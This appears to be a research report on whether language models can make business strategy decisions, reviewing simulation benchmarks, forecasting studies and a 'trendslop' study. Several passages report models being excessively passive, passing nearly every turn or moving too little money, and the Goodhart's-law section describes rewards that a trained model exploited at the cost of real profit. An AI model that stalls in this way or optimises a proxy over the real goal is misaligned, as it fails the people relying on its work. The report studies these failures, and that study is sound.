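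A model's best run can overstate how well it performs. GPT-5.6 Sol made $11.3 million in one run and went bankrupt around day 190 in the other two. A company gets only one run, so its board would care at least as much about the two failures. All three runs used the same random seed, the number that fixes the simulation's chance events, so they show how much a model's own behaviour varies but not how it would cope with a different market.

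The simple rule made more money than the models, but the comparison favored it. The rule keeps prices fixed, concentrates advertising and product development on a few customer groups, and adjusts capacity to recent use. Chen and colleagues tried many combinations of settings for it in the simulation and reported the best one, whereas the models had no trial runs. The result still shows that a steady, unremarkable plan could have made more money than any of the models did.

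CEO-Bench has no human baseline, so nobody knows whether $12.6 million is a good result. Chen and colleagues estimate a maximum of roughly $2.2 billion, but that assumes near-perfect pricing for all 26 customer groups. A human manager, who would also have to guess at the customers' hidden preferences, might earn far less.

The better models did some of what a competent manager would do. Every week, each model had to forecast its cash balance four weeks ahead. In the first month, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made much smaller errors than the three weak models used for comparison. They also put more of their advertising into the channels that worked. Claude Fable 5 spent 88% of its development money on improvements for particular customer groups, compared with 11% for Grok 4.20.

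The models failed in very different ways. Claude Opus 4.7 cut spending early and waited, and its best run ended with about $71,000. Grok 4.20 lasted 36 days on average, so it lost about $28,000 a day.

Part of the difference comes from the software around the model. When Chen and colleagues ran Claude Fable 5 through Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol through Codex, both coding tools, the models acted less often and made less money. The researchers suspect the cause was the tools' built-in instructions, which are written for software work. A poor result in a simulation may therefore reflect the set-up as well as the model's judgement.

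### Eleven years as a finance chief

Human players clearly outperformed the language models in *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (Han, Qian and colleagues, 2026). In its simulation, EnterpriseArena, the player spends 132 simulated months managing the finances of a consumer lending company that starts with $15 million in cash.

Each month the player chooses between closing the books to get an accurate picture of the firm's finances, trying to raise money, and passing. Raising money takes foresight because an attempt may fail, a successful one brings in 70% to 100% of the amount requested, and the cash takes one to six months to arrive. A player who waits until the firm has three months of cash left could find willing investors and still go bankrupt before the money arrives. Economic conditions become unfavorable for the firm between about month 40 and month 60.

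Two finance professionals, with more than eight and more than 14 years of experience, both kept the company alive to the end and scored $152.2 million on average. The best model, the small Qwen3.5-9B, survived four of its five runs and averaged $78.8 million. Five of the 11 models survived none of their runs. Han and colleagues report a survival rate of 16% across all model runs, although this seems to leave out Gemini 3.1 Pro, which survived half of its runs.

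Many of the models hardly acted. GPT-5.4 checked the firm's finances at the start and then passed in 99% of months until the cash ran out. The largest Qwen model kept making forecasts but never closed the books, and it delayed raising money until it was almost too late. The professionals closed the books in 94% of months and built up a large reserve before the downturn. They tried to raise money only a few times, and most of those attempts succeeded.

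However, the two professionals seem to be the same people who checked the simulator for realism, since Han and colleagues describe both pairs as having the same years of experience. The checkers had reviewed the full course of a simulated company's finances, so if they also played, they may have known that a downturn was coming. A model playing for the first time couldn't have known that.

The scoring rule also favours raising money over building a business:

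score = 5 × revenue in the final year + cash at the end − $5,000 × number of times the player used a research tool

The scoring rule doesn't subtract outstanding debt or adjust for shares sold to investors. The professionals raised $207.1 million on average and ended with $136.7 million in cash, which made up about 90% of their score. Their company had spent far more cash than it started with. The professionals may well have been better finance chiefs than the models, but the gap in scores mostly reflects how much outside money each player raised and kept.

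Han and colleagues emphasise that Qwen3.5-9B did far better than a version with more than 40 times as many parameters. The small model survived four of its five runs, and the large one survived one of five. If the two were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five, so the result is only weak evidence about whether size helps.

### How boldly to move money

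Dai, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be CEOs?*, tested models on a narrower decision, how to shift money between a company's divisions. (Their benchmark is also called CEO-Bench but is unrelated to the start-up simulation.) The model reads conflicting advice from four executives. For example, the finance chief worries about debt, while the marketing chief sees a chance to grow. The model then decides how much to take from each division and where to put it, given what the company did in earlier rounds.

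Almost all the plans obeyed the rules, such as spending no more than the company had. The most common fault, found in 21 of the 65 cases, was moving too little money for the company's situation. In one scenario, the market for a fast-growing division suddenly shrank by 35%. Claude 3.5 Haiku moved only 3% of the company's resources and kept its earlier plan. Its stated reason was that the division still had long-term potential. Qwen-Plus moved 22% and got the highest score.

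Dai and colleagues set their own limits for when a plan is too timid, and some of their verdicts are debatable. In another scenario, the company had about eight months of cash left. The technology chief warned that the growing division couldn't absorb more than six percentage points of extra funding until it had better infrastructure. Gemma moved 14%, most or all of it to that division, and scored 82. Nemotron moved 6%, was judged too cautious, and scored 61. A board that took the warning seriously might have preferred Nemotron's plan.

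The study also covers only five small or older models, runs each scenario once and has no human baseline, so on its own it would be weak evidence. But the same tendency to hold back appeared in Back Bay Battery and EnterpriseArena, and in Claude Opus 4.7's run at the start-up. Those simulations have different designers and scoring rules, so excessive caution is probably a weakness of many of these models. Grok's rapid bankruptcies show that not all models share it.

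### Newer models

The newest models in these four studies, such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, came out before September 2026, and results from games suggest that later models may do better. In the card game *Slay the Spire*, the player builds a deck while fighting a series of enemies, so a card chosen early can help or hurt for the rest of the game. Epoch AI's Benjamin Ou and Simon Chen reported in October 2026 that leading models were winning at least 90% of games at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest. A few months earlier, leading models could barely win at all.

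Progress at learning from experience is less certain. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) described EBR-bench, a test based on a complex board game, which suggested that models struggle to improve at a hard task by attempting it. That would be a serious weakness in a manager. But games have known rules and quick results, so even rapid progress at *Slay the Spire* is only indirect evidence about running a company.

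### Rivals that respond

A decision is even harder when someone else is trying to anticipate it. Suppose the pump maker doesn't buy its competitor, and each firm chooses a high or low price every year. The table shows the pump maker's yearly profit in millions of dollars.

| | Competitor's price is high | Competitor's price is low |
|---|---|---|
| Pump maker's price is high | 10 | 1 |
| Pump maker's price is low | 15 | 4 |

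In any single year, a low price earns more than a high one, whatever the competitor does. But suppose the competitor starts with a high price and responds to a price cut by charging a low price from the next year on. Over two years, cutting the price earns 15 + 4 = 19, while keeping it high earns 10 + 10 = 20, and the gap grows by 6 every year after that. A model that treats the competitor's price as fixed will start a price war. A model that keeps its own price high even after the competitor has cut will earn 1 a year when it could earn 4.

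Dai and colleagues reviewed earlier studies of language models in games and negotiations. The common failures they list include cooperating too much, modelling opponents poorly and having inconsistent attitudes to risk.

The business simulations hardly test how well models compete against rivals that react to them. In Back Bay Battery, foreign competitors push prices down around the fourth year regardless of what the player has done. EnterpriseArena has no competitor that reacts to the player.

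The start-up simulation comes closest. Its competitors raise the quality customers expect, partly on a fixed schedule and partly in response to the player. When they respond, expectations rise by 20% to 50% of the improvement the player has made so far. If NovaMind has improved its product by 10 points, customers will expect 2 to 5 points more. Improvements aimed at a particular customer group are harder to copy, which may be one reason Claude Fable 5's spending worked well.

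Chen and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 did much better when they removed the competitors, so competition accounts for a good part of the difficulty. But these competitors only follow a formula. They don't try to predict NovaMind's next move, and they can't bluff or lose money for a year to drive it out of business.

NovaMind's large customers are a little more like real opponents, because they make counter-offers and can walk away. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.5 searched records of past negotiations for signs of what these customers wanted. This skill is useful, but a customer's hidden preferences are much easier to learn than the plans of a rival who is also studying the model. Allen and McDonald recommend simulations in which models play against each other and against people. Until researchers run such contests in realistic business settings, there is little evidence about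 how well models would handle a determined competitor, and even less about a hostile government in an international crisis.

### What a simulation leaves out

The designers of a simulation decide in advance what will work. Back Bay Battery teaches a well-known theory about established firms that neglect new technologies, and its new technology takes off if the manager invests in it early and steadily. In the real world, many promising technologies fail. A model that doesn't invest in supercapacitors gets a low score, but the same caution might serve a company well if most of the new technologies it could back would fail. To test whether it would, researchers would need simulations in which the new technology sometimes succeeds and sometimes doesn't.

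Simulations also limit the player to moves the designers thought of. In the start-up simulation, a single number represents the quality of NovaMind's product. Chen and colleagues chose this because they had found no reliable way to judge a model's ideas for changing the product. A player can spend money to raise the number but can't come up with a different product, so it can't reach the fourth level of the causal ladder, where a strategist finds a new way to create value. The simulation also leaves out fundraising, security and legal compliance.

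These simulations mostly leave out other people too. Han and colleagues point out that a real finance chief works with a board and the heads of other departments, while the player in EnterpriseArena decides alone. The simulations also have no employees who hide bad news from the boss or resign in protest. If the pump maker bought its competitor, much would depend on whether the competitor's best engineers stayed, and a manager might learn more about that from visiting the factory than from any database.

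Some of these omissions probably make the models look worse than they are. A company that used a model to plan its strategy wouldn't normally wipe the model's working memory every week, and someone would notice if the model did nothing for three years while the cash ran out. An experienced colleague could have rescued many of the failed runs by asking once about the bank balance.

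## Why better reasoning methods might improve a model's decisions

Some researchers expect language models to overtake human strategists by making better use of computation, whether or not the models ever think about business as people do. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Limited attention, limited memory and inconsistency hold back human strategic judgement.
2. Language models suffer much less from these limits.
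3. Reasoning methods, which spend more computation or structure on a decision, turn that advantage into better choices.
4. So models' decisions will improve as reasoning methods improve.

The claim about people is well supported, but the evidence on reasoning methods is mixed and comes mostly from forecasts of events settled within weeks. Training models on real results has produced some of the largest gains, but it is hard to apply to strategy, where results are few and slow to arrive.

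### What limits human judgement

In the 1940s Herbert Simon, who studied how organisations make decisions, argued that managers can't weigh every option because their attention and ability to process information are limited. Researchers call this bounded rationality. According to Csaszar and colleagues, it leads managers to rely on rules of thumb and analogies, neglect how often similar ventures fail, and put too much confidence in fragile theories. Office politics and layers of hierarchy also distort the information that reaches the top.

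People are inconsistent too. The same manager may answer the same question differently on different days, and psychologists call this unwanted variation noise. It adds to any systematic error, or bias:

average squared error = bias² + noise²

Suppose the pump maker can afford to enter either Mexico or Poland, but not both, and that its Mexican sales would be $50 million a year. Its managers' estimates average $60 million and typically vary by $20 million around that figure, so their average squared error is 10² + 20² = 500. A program with the same bias but no noise would always answer $60 million, for a squared error of 100. But a program that always answered $75 million would do worse than the managers despite its consistency, with a squared error of 625.

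People also disagree with each other. In the Kickstarter tournament, three investors with similar training read the same summaries and ranked the projects very differently.

### "Unbounding rationality"

Csaszar calls the systematic loosening of these limits "unbounding rationality". His essay in the debate published as *Can AI Do Strategy?* divides strategic thinking into representing the problem, searching for options and combining judgements. A model could represent the Mexican and Polish markets in more detail than any manager could, consider many more ways of entering them, and combine the judgements of simulated experts who have no career interests to protect.

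But models have limits much like those Simon described in managers. *LLMs as Strategic Agents* (2025) found that models often restrict how deeply they reason about what other players believe, and sometimes fall back on rules of thumb in more complex settings.

A model may have the right information and still not use it. In *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026) had 16 models buy fruit and vegetables for simulated wholesalers over 90-day quarters. The models could search the firm's records and keep notes, but only three earned more on average than a fixed buying rule.

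The models often wrote the right diagnosis in their notes but didn't act on it, so forgetting doesn't explain these mistakes. In 136 cases a model wrote down a forecast of demand, and in 107 of them it stocked less than 60% of that amount. GPT-6 Astra, the top scorer, noted that broccoli had been out of stock for seven days, kept ordering too little, and ran out on nine of the next ten days. When the researchers reran such episodes for two models with the extra orders that the notes called for, the business gained between 1.3% and 2.7% of sales.

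### Analysis before the answer

The simplest reasoning method is to ask the model for an analysis before a decision. Each word a model writes depends on the words before it, so a model that has to choose immediately between Mexico and Poland as a market can't build on intermediate results. If it first writes out the likely demand, competitors and costs in each country, it can use all of them in its decision. This reduces oversights and arithmetic mistakes, but not errors caused by missing or false information.

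*FutureSim* (2026) replays world events and tests how well models predict them. GPT-5.5 became more accurate as its reasoning effort increased. The largest improvement came between no reasoning and a little, and accuracy hardly improved beyond the "high" setting. Its probabilities were especially bad without reasoning, so reasoning seems to help with calibration. When a model is well calibrated, events it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time.

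The benefit also depends on the task. In *GIM* (2026), a benchmark that mixes several kinds of thinking, moving from a medium to a high thinking budget improved logical reasoning about twice as much as world knowledge. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o4-mini wrote more than eight times as much reasoning at higher effort, but its accuracy on fact-heavy questions barely changed. If the choice of Poland depends on whether a local distributor is about to sign with a rival, the model can't find that out by thinking longer.

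Organising a model's analysis better may help more than making it longer. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) compared a method that breaks a question into parts with one that lets the model think and search the web. On 90 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, GPT-5.4 forecast better with the structured method at every level of effort. The advantage was largest at low effort. At medium and high effort, the model also made far fewer searches with the structured method.

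For the pump maker, the parts might be getting its pumps certified in Mexico (80%), signing a distributor once they are certified (70%), and reaching the sales target with that distributor (60%). The chance that all three happen is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 34%. A director who thinks 34% is too low can point to the estimate that seems wrong, which is much harder with a single overall guess.

### Comparing the options in both orders

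To guard against the order bias that Doshi and colleagues found, the board can ask the model to compare Mexico with Poland and then, in a separate conversation, Poland with Mexico.

Suppose the model rates Mexico two points higher than Poland but adds five points to whichever market it reads about first. Mexico wins by seven points when it comes first, and Poland wins by three when it comes first. The board can tell from this reversal that the model's preference is weaker than its bias. If the model rated Mexico eight points higher, Mexico would win in either order.

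Csaszar and colleagues didn't report how the models in the Kickstarter tournament would have done if each pair had been compared in only one order, so we can't tell how much the second comparison helps. The method doesn't correct a bias that affects both orders equally, such as a preference for confident prose. Comparison also produces only a ranking. If both markets would lose money, the model will still pick one unless the board adds "enter neither" to the options.

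### Pooling several judgements

The board could also ask several models, or one model in several roles, such as a finance chief and a Mexican customer, and average the answers. This works well when the forecasters make different mistakes. If *n* forecasts have the same typical error *s*, and the correlation between any two of their errors is *r*, the typical error of the average is

*s* × √(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*)

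Averaging forecasts reduces noise but leaves the mistakes the forecasters share. If five forecasts each have a typical error of $10 million and their errors are unrelated, their average is typically off by about $4.5 million. If the errors correlate at 0.8, the average is off by about $9.2 million, and averaging a thousand forecasts would only reduce that to about $8.9 million.

Combining forecasts from copies of one model may help little because the copies have so much in common. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) asked Alibaba's Qwen3-32B for seven forecasts of each event and took the median. The Brier score improved only from 0.247 to 0.239 on questions from Metaculus, and got slightly worse on a second set of questions. In their survey, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) conclude that extra computation helps when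 it diversifies or filters the information, but that repeating the same input adds little.

The tournament provides similar evidence. Rankings from all but the smallest GPT-5 model correlated with each other at 0.80 or more, so these models probably made many of the same mistakes. The pooled rankings of the three best models correlated with the results at about 0.69, below the 0.74 that Gemini 2.5 Pro achieved alone. Pooling Gemini with GPT-5 Mini gave 0.77, but a gain this small could easily be due to chance.

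Still, a firm couldn't have known Gemini would do best until the campaigns had ended, so the fair comparison is between pooling and a model the firm might have picked beforehand. Pooling looks better by that standard because it protects against choosing a bad model.

### Structured debate

In a debate, the models receive each other's arguments before giving a final answer. Csaszar proposes a version with several rounds, in which one model drafts a plan, another criticizes it, a third plays the competitors and a fourth plays the customers. The pump maker's models might draft a plan for Mexico, identify the risk that a local manufacturer would cut its prices, and then revise the plan or switch to Poland.

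A language model can cheaply produce a long list of objections to a plan, which a junior employee might hesitate to put to the chief executive. In their 2024 study, Csaszar and colleagues described a business school that planned to spend a $1 billion gift on becoming a centre for technology and entrepreneurship. GPT-4 produced 15 objections, including that a curriculum built on current trends would soon be out of date. The researchers judged them to be reasonable points that an expert might raise.

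Discussion can also make people's estimates more accurate. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026) cites experiments in which small groups discussed a question and agreed on an estimate. The average of the groups' estimates was more accurate than the average of a large crowd whose members had answered alone.

Csaszar predicts that having models debate will also work better than a single prompt, but the measured gain in forecasting is small. Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, had models review each other's forecasts on 202 questions. When three different models had the same information, the review reduced their log loss, a measure that penalizes confident mistakes, by about 4%. That is roughly like raising the probability given to the actual outcome from 61% to 62%. The review did not improve forecasts when the three models were copies of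 the same one.

Even this gain is uncertain, because the researchers tested four set-ups and the p-value of 0.017 is above the 0.0125 threshold that a strict correction would require. Debate can expose an objection that one model missed, but it can't correct an error that all the models share, and a persuasive model may talk the others out of a correct answer.

### Simulating outcomes and searching for options

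A model can also write a small simulation of each market, with ranges for demand, prices and delays, and run it thousands of times. The board then sees a spread of possible results for Mexico and Poland instead of one figure for each.

Suppose entering Mexico gains $60 million if demand is high and loses $10 million if it is low, with equal chances. There is also a 50% chance of a price war, which would cost another $20 million. If the two risks are unrelated, the average result is a gain of $15 million, and there is a 25% chance of the worst case, a loss of $30 million. But local manufacturers may cut prices when demand is low. If price wars happen whenever demand is low and never otherwise, the average is still $15 million, but the chance of the worst case doubles to 50%. Simulation helps people combine several uncertainties at once, which they find difficult. It does not correct errors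 in the assumptions, and here wrongly assuming that the two risks are unrelated could halve the estimated chance of a $30 million loss.

An exact simulator is useful because it can show what a different decision would have earned, as the reruns by Bansal and colleagues did for the missing broccoli orders. But no firm has an exact simulator of the Mexican pump market. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde suggest building "market engines", realistic simulations of competition in which models could practise as robots do in simulated physics. There is little evidence so far that simulations written by models improve real strategic decisions.

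Csaszar also hopes that computers will search through millions of combinations of business models and markets. Chess programs succeed by searching through many possible moves, even when they judge positions fairly roughly. But the rules of chess determine exactly which position each move leads to, whereas strategists can't predict the results of their decisions that precisely. Rough judgement is then a serious problem in strategy, because a large search tends to find the options whose value the model has overestimated most.

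Suppose a model evaluates a million options that are all worth nothing, and its estimates are typically off by $10 million in either direction. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the best-looking option will appear to be worth about $49 million. With only ten options, it would appear to be worth about $15 million. A wider search can still find better options, but the firm has to check the top-ranked ones with fresh evidence before it believes the estimates.

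### Training on results

Unlike these methods, training on results adjusts the model's parameters so that it reasons differently next time. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B news from before a cutoff date and had it write four separate analyses of whether some later event would happen, each ending in a probability *p*. Each analysis scored log(*p*) if the event happened and log(1 − *p*) if it didn't. Training then made the analyses that scored above the average of the four more likely and the others less likely.

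Suppose a model is asked whether Mexico will cut its tariff on pumps this year, and its four forecasts are 90%, 70%, 50% and 20%. If the tariff falls, the forecasts score −0.11, −0.36, −0.69 and −1.61, and average −0.69. Training most strengthens the reasoning behind the 90% forecast, even though 70% may have been the best estimate from the available evidence. Over thousands of events, though, honest probabilities score best, because a model that gives 90% when it should give 70% loses more in total on the events that don't happen than it gains on those that do.

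The model learned from 5,120 events. The researchers then tested it on 293 Metaculus questions from a later period.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, one forecast | 0.247 | 0.218 |
| Qwen3-32B, median of seven | 0.239 | 0.229 |
| Qwen3-235B, one forecast | 0.211 | 0.191 |
| Qwen3-32B after training on results | 0.179 | 0.104 |

Training improved the model's forecasting score by 27% and roughly halved its calibration error. The trained model also beat one with seven times as many parameters. But before training, it did barely better than always answering 50%. The result shows that a weak forecaster can learn a lot from outcomes, but it is weaker evidence of how much the best models could still gain.

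Two other studies support the finding. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), Turtel, Franklin and colleagues trained a small model that forecast about as accurately as OpenAI's o1 and was better calibrated. *FutureWorld* (2026) trained three open-source systems on live events as the outcomes arrived, and all three improved over successive rounds.

Strategy offers far fewer results to learn from. The events in *Future-as-Label* were settled within days or weeks, whereas the pump maker might enter three foreign markets in a decade. *AlphaBet* (2026) gets more from each event by using one outcome to grade forecasts made on several earlier dates. The pump maker could likewise grade a forecast from every quarter of its Mexican venture. But all those grades would depend on the same outcome, so a lucky success would reward every forecast that had predicted success.

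*Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) points out that any training on results can reward lucky guesses and punish sound forecasts. Xu and colleagues warn that training on single outcomes may also teach a model to write justifications that fit what happened, rather than draw conclusions supported by the earlier evidence. One alternative is to grade the reasoning against a checklist, such as whether it considered how similar ventures had fared. This gives quicker feedback, but a model could learn to mention past ventures without letting them affect its conclusions.

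Bansal and colleagues came closer to training a manager. To train the smaller model Qwen3.8-27B, they restored the simulated wholesalers to a point late in an earlier model's run. Qwen played from that point to the end of the quarter four times, and training rewarded the attempts that made more profit than the earlier model had. This worked better than training a related model to copy the actions from successful runs. The copying model broke down in 17 of 24 attempts and never beat the original.

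The trained model stuck to its decisions more consistently when running a wholesaler it had never seen. It switched off its protection against short deliveries to customers about once per quarter, compared with almost six times before training. Quarters with losses above $10,000 fell from three in 12 to one in 12. It still lost an average of $4,495 per quarter, which was $1,489 less than the untrained model, but that difference could be due to chance. Avoiding short deliveries had become expensive because the model held too little stock and kept buying emergency supplies at about two and a half times the wholesale price.

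### Reasoning in the Kickstarter tournament

The tournament offers some evidence about which abilities matter for foresight. Models that scored higher on Humanity's Last Exam tended to predict the fundraising results better. When a model's score was one standard deviation higher, the correlation between its predictions and the results was 0.084 higher on average. For MMLU-Pro, a test of broad academic knowledge, the increase was 0.029, which could be due to chance. The University of Michigan's *AI outperformed humans in a prediction tournament featuring technology ventures* presents this as a sign that foresight depends on connecting ideas across fields.

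That reading is plausible, but results from 19 models aren't enough to establish it. The estimate for MMLU-Pro is so imprecise that the true figure could be as high as 0.10, so the data don't show that reasoning matters more than knowledge. Twelve of the models also scored between 83% and 88% on MMLU-Pro, so it is poor at distinguishing between good models. Humanity's Last Exam requires a lot of specialist knowledge as well as reasoning. The 19 models also aren't independent, since three are GPT-5 with different reasoning settings.

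Comparing versions of the same model is more informative, and the results conflict. The reasoning version of Grok 4 Fast ranked the projects far better than the version without reasoning. With DeepSeek 3.2, the version without reasoning did better, although it had scored less than half as high as the reasoning version on Humanity's Last Exam. GPT-5 scored 18% on that exam at low effort and 27% at high effort, but its success in the tournament hardly changed.

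Reasoning seemed to help Grok and DeepSeek pick the biggest winners. Each model's top five projects captured 89% of the available money with reasoning, but without it Grok's captured 42% and DeepSeek's 83%. However, two projects raised most of that money, so a single project could account for most of Grok's gap, and a much smaller project for most of DeepSeek's.

The tournament also probably understates the effect of reasoning, because every model had to write an analysis of about 300 words before choosing. Even the versions "without reasoning" were therefore using the simplest reasoning method, so the comparison tests only the value of further thinking. *FutureSim* also found that the first step up from no reasoning helps most.

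### Making strategy checkable

Csaszar thinks the main obstacle to making models better at strategy is the lack of a clear signal of success. A chess program can learn because every game ends in a win, a loss or a draw. Strategy has no comparable signal, so Csaszar wants researchers to build three kinds of test. In the first, models predict results such as share-price reactions or the success of product launches. In the second, experts compare plans written by models with plans written by people. The third would test models for qualities one would want in a chief executive, such as knowledge of the industry, attitude to risk and the ability to reason about causes.

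The proposal is sensible, because without such tests nobody can tell whether a new reasoning method works. But training models on the tests is risky because, according to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A model rewarded for share-price reactions would learn to recommend deals that investors like on the day of the announcement, and one rewarded for experts' ratings would learn to write plans that impress experts.

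Bansal and colleagues ran into this problem on a small scale. They first rewarded a model for restocking individual products well each day. The daily score rose but profit over 90 days fell, because the score ignored delivery charges, ageing stock and the cash that all the products shared. Rewarding profit also caused problems. A run that crashed counted as a $65,000 loss, so other attempts from the same starting point looked excellent by comparison, even when they had earned over $3,000 less than the earlier model. Under this scheme, the share of runs that finished fell from 100% to 69%. It worked better to score each attempt only on whether it did better or worse than the earlier model's run.

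These failures were easy to find because the simulation produced a true profit figure after 90 days. A company that trained a model on quarterly sales might not discover for years that the model had been neglecting research. Market prices would provide faster feedback, but Xu and colleagues note that prices also reflect herding and other mistakes by traders.

So the argument's conclusion is best supported where good feedback is quick and plentiful. Models will probably keep getting better at forecasting tariffs, prices and product launches, and a board can use those forecasts. The improvement is much less certain to carry over to decisions that take years to play out. In the Back Bay simulation, several later models did worse than earlier ones even though they were stronger on other tests.

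A partial solution is to train a model on one set of measures and judge it on another, as Bansal and colleagues did by holding back one wholesaler until the end. The pump maker could train a model on quick results, such as whether distributors sign or customers reorder, and judge it on the profits of ventures left out of the training. Three new markets in a decade would provide too few examples, so the company would need to share records with many other firms, including some competitors.

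## The objection that models give everyone the same generic advice

A model can reason well and still be a poor adviser if it recommends much the same strategy to every company. Critics say such generic advice ignores the company's situation, and that even sound advice gives a company no edge if its rivals have received it too. There is good evidence that models respond too little to a company's circumstances, but much less evidence about how often their advice is wrong. The worry about rivals rests mostly on theory.

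### The trendslop study

Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026), in *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return*, used the word "trendslop" for advice that follows management fashion instead of the company's needs. They had seven leading models, including GPT-5 and versions of Claude, Gemini and Grok, choose between opposed strategies. A summary of the research, the University of Duisburg-Essen's *AI Strategy Consulting*, lists the seven choices:

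- exploring new opportunities or exploiting existing strengths
- centralising or decentralising
- putting the short term or the long term first
- competing or collaborating
- making radical or incremental changes
- offering something unique (differentiation) or selling a standard product at low cost (commoditisation)
- replacing workers with AI (automation) or using AI to help them (augmentation)

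Almost all the models favoured differentiation, augmentation and the long term. They differed noticeably only on whether to explore or exploit, where ChatGPT leaned towards exploring and other models more towards exploiting.

The models' preferences were hard to shift. The researchers ran 15,000 simulations, and in many cases neither rewording the question nor asking for pros and cons removed the preference, as Rogelberg (2026) reported in *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere*. Describing the company in more detail also had a limited effect, a shift of about 11% according to the newsletter Weekly AI Marketing Brief. If that means percentage points, a model that recommended differentiation to 95 out of 100 companies would still recommend it to 84 after learning more about each one.

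Romasanta and colleagues attribute the models' preference to the text they learn from. In business writing, "differentiation" and "augmentation" sound progressive, while "commoditisation" sounds like failure. This explanation is plausible, but a model's answers alone can't establish it. A more direct test would describe the same strategy in different words. If the preference shrank when "commoditisation" was replaced with "offering the best price in the market", the wording would be at least partly responsible.

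### Order effects and "do both"

The order bias that Doshi and colleagues found could distort a study like this one. If a model favours whichever option comes first, a researcher who always lists differentiation first will overstate the model's preference for it.

*Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites earlier research that traces part of the order effect to labels such as A and B, because models favour some labels regardless of the options attached to them. It also cites a conjecture that order matters most when a model is unsure between its top choices. If that is right, order effects should be a particular problem in strategy, because boards mostly need advice on hard decisions.

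Unless forced to choose, models often recommend both options, such as being distinctive and cheap. Suppose the pump maker has $10 million to invest. An automated production line that would make it the cheapest supplier costs $8 million, and so does a design service for customers with unusual needs. If the company follows the advice to do both, it may end up with two half-finished projects. Some firms combine low costs with a distinctive product, but they need a specific way to do it, such as a production line flexible enough to make custom pumps cheaply.

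### Is the fashionable answer wrong?

Romasanta and colleagues expected that advice based on each company's details would vary. It should, but not necessarily evenly. Suppose a model tells a share *p* of companies to differentiate, whatever their circumstances, and differentiation is really the better choice for a share *q*. The share of companies that get the right advice is

*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)

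If differentiation suits 80% of companies, a model that always recommends it is right 80% of the time, while a coin toss is right only half the time. If differentiation suits exactly half, both are right half the time. So an even split between the two answers is no better than always giving the same one, unless the model can tell which companies need which advice.

Differentiation may suit more than half of companies, because only one firm in a market can have the lowest costs and most of its competitors need another way to attract customers. The study is therefore stronger evidence that models are insensitive to context than that they are wrong. Even the insensitivity depends partly on what the models were told about each company. Knowing that a firm is a start-up and not a conglomerate doesn't tell an adviser whether its customers care only about price.

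A board also needs to know whether its other advisers would do better. Romasanta and colleagues compare the models to a junior consultant "parroting what's popular rather than what's right for a particular situation". The comparison suggests that people follow fashion too. In *The Big Con*, which Rogelberg cites, the economists Mariana Mazzucato and Rosie Collington argue that many consultants create only an impression of value. If experienced consultants gave much the same answers to the seven questions, a company would lose little by asking a model instead.

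### A test with known best answers

Researchers could measure how often models are wrong by writing pairs of cases that differ only in one fact, which reverses the right answer. For example, both cases could describe the pump maker selling 100,000 pumps a year and considering a quieter model that costs $35 more to make. In one case, customers would pay $60 more for the quieter model, so the firm would gain $2.5 million a year. In the other, they would pay only $20 more, so the firm would lose $1.5 million a year.

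The invented results below show how such a test would separate a preference from a failure to respond to the facts.

| | Recommends the quieter pump when it pays | Recommends it when it doesn't | Difference | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always differentiates | 100% | 100% | 0 | 50% |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| Leans towards differentiation but uses the facts | 90% | 40% | 50 points | 75% |

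The last model's advice is still useful, although it recommends differentiation in 65% of cases and so might seem to favor whatever is fashionable. Most current models could probably do a calculation this simple. Harder cases would scatter the facts across board papers and surround them with fashionable language that suggests the wrong answer.

The resource-allocation test by Dai and colleagues comes fairly close to this design. It scores each plan against ranges that suit the company's condition, so a model can fail by moving too much money or too little. Qwen-Plus moved 22% of the company's resources when a growing market suddenly shrank, but only 7% when cash was short. Claude 3.5 Haiku moved 3% and 21% in the same two situations and scored low both times. These models clearly responded to context, though not always in the right direction, and they gave very different advice. The evidence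 is thin, but it suggests that models give less uniform answers when they produce a budget from detailed figures than when they choose between two slogans.

A model's stated advice may also differ from what it does when it runs a business. ChatGPT leaned towards exploring new opportunities in the trendslop study, but in the Back Bay simulation GPT-5 protected the old battery business and proposed pausing research on its replacement. Favouring the long term reduced the current year's profit in the simulation, a trade-off that is absent when a model answers an abstract question. A board that wants to know how a model would set priorities should therefore ask it to divide up a budget.

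### Newer models and more reasoning

Larger models and longer reasoning reduce order effects on questions with a known answer. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, moved the correct answer among four positions in a test of general knowledge. The accuracy of the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, varied by as much as 57 percentage points, while GPT-5.2's varied by between two and eight, depending on the prompt. Moving the answer had almost no effect on the accuracy of reasoning models.

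The evidence on questions of judgement is less reassuring. In *Tampered ML* (2026), models had to choose between a research proposal and a version with a planted flaw. They often picked the sound proposal when the two were presented in one order but not in the other, and Claude Opus 4.6 was one of the most visibly affected. When Opus was right in only one order, its explanation for the correct choice identified the flaw 92% of the time, so it could usually find the flaw even though its choice depended on the order.

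Reasoning can worsen order bias in small models, meaning their tendency to favor an option because it comes first or second. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) had four small models explain their reasoning before making economic choices. The estimated order bias grew in three and changed direction in the fourth. A board should therefore present the options in both orders even if it uses a reasoning model.

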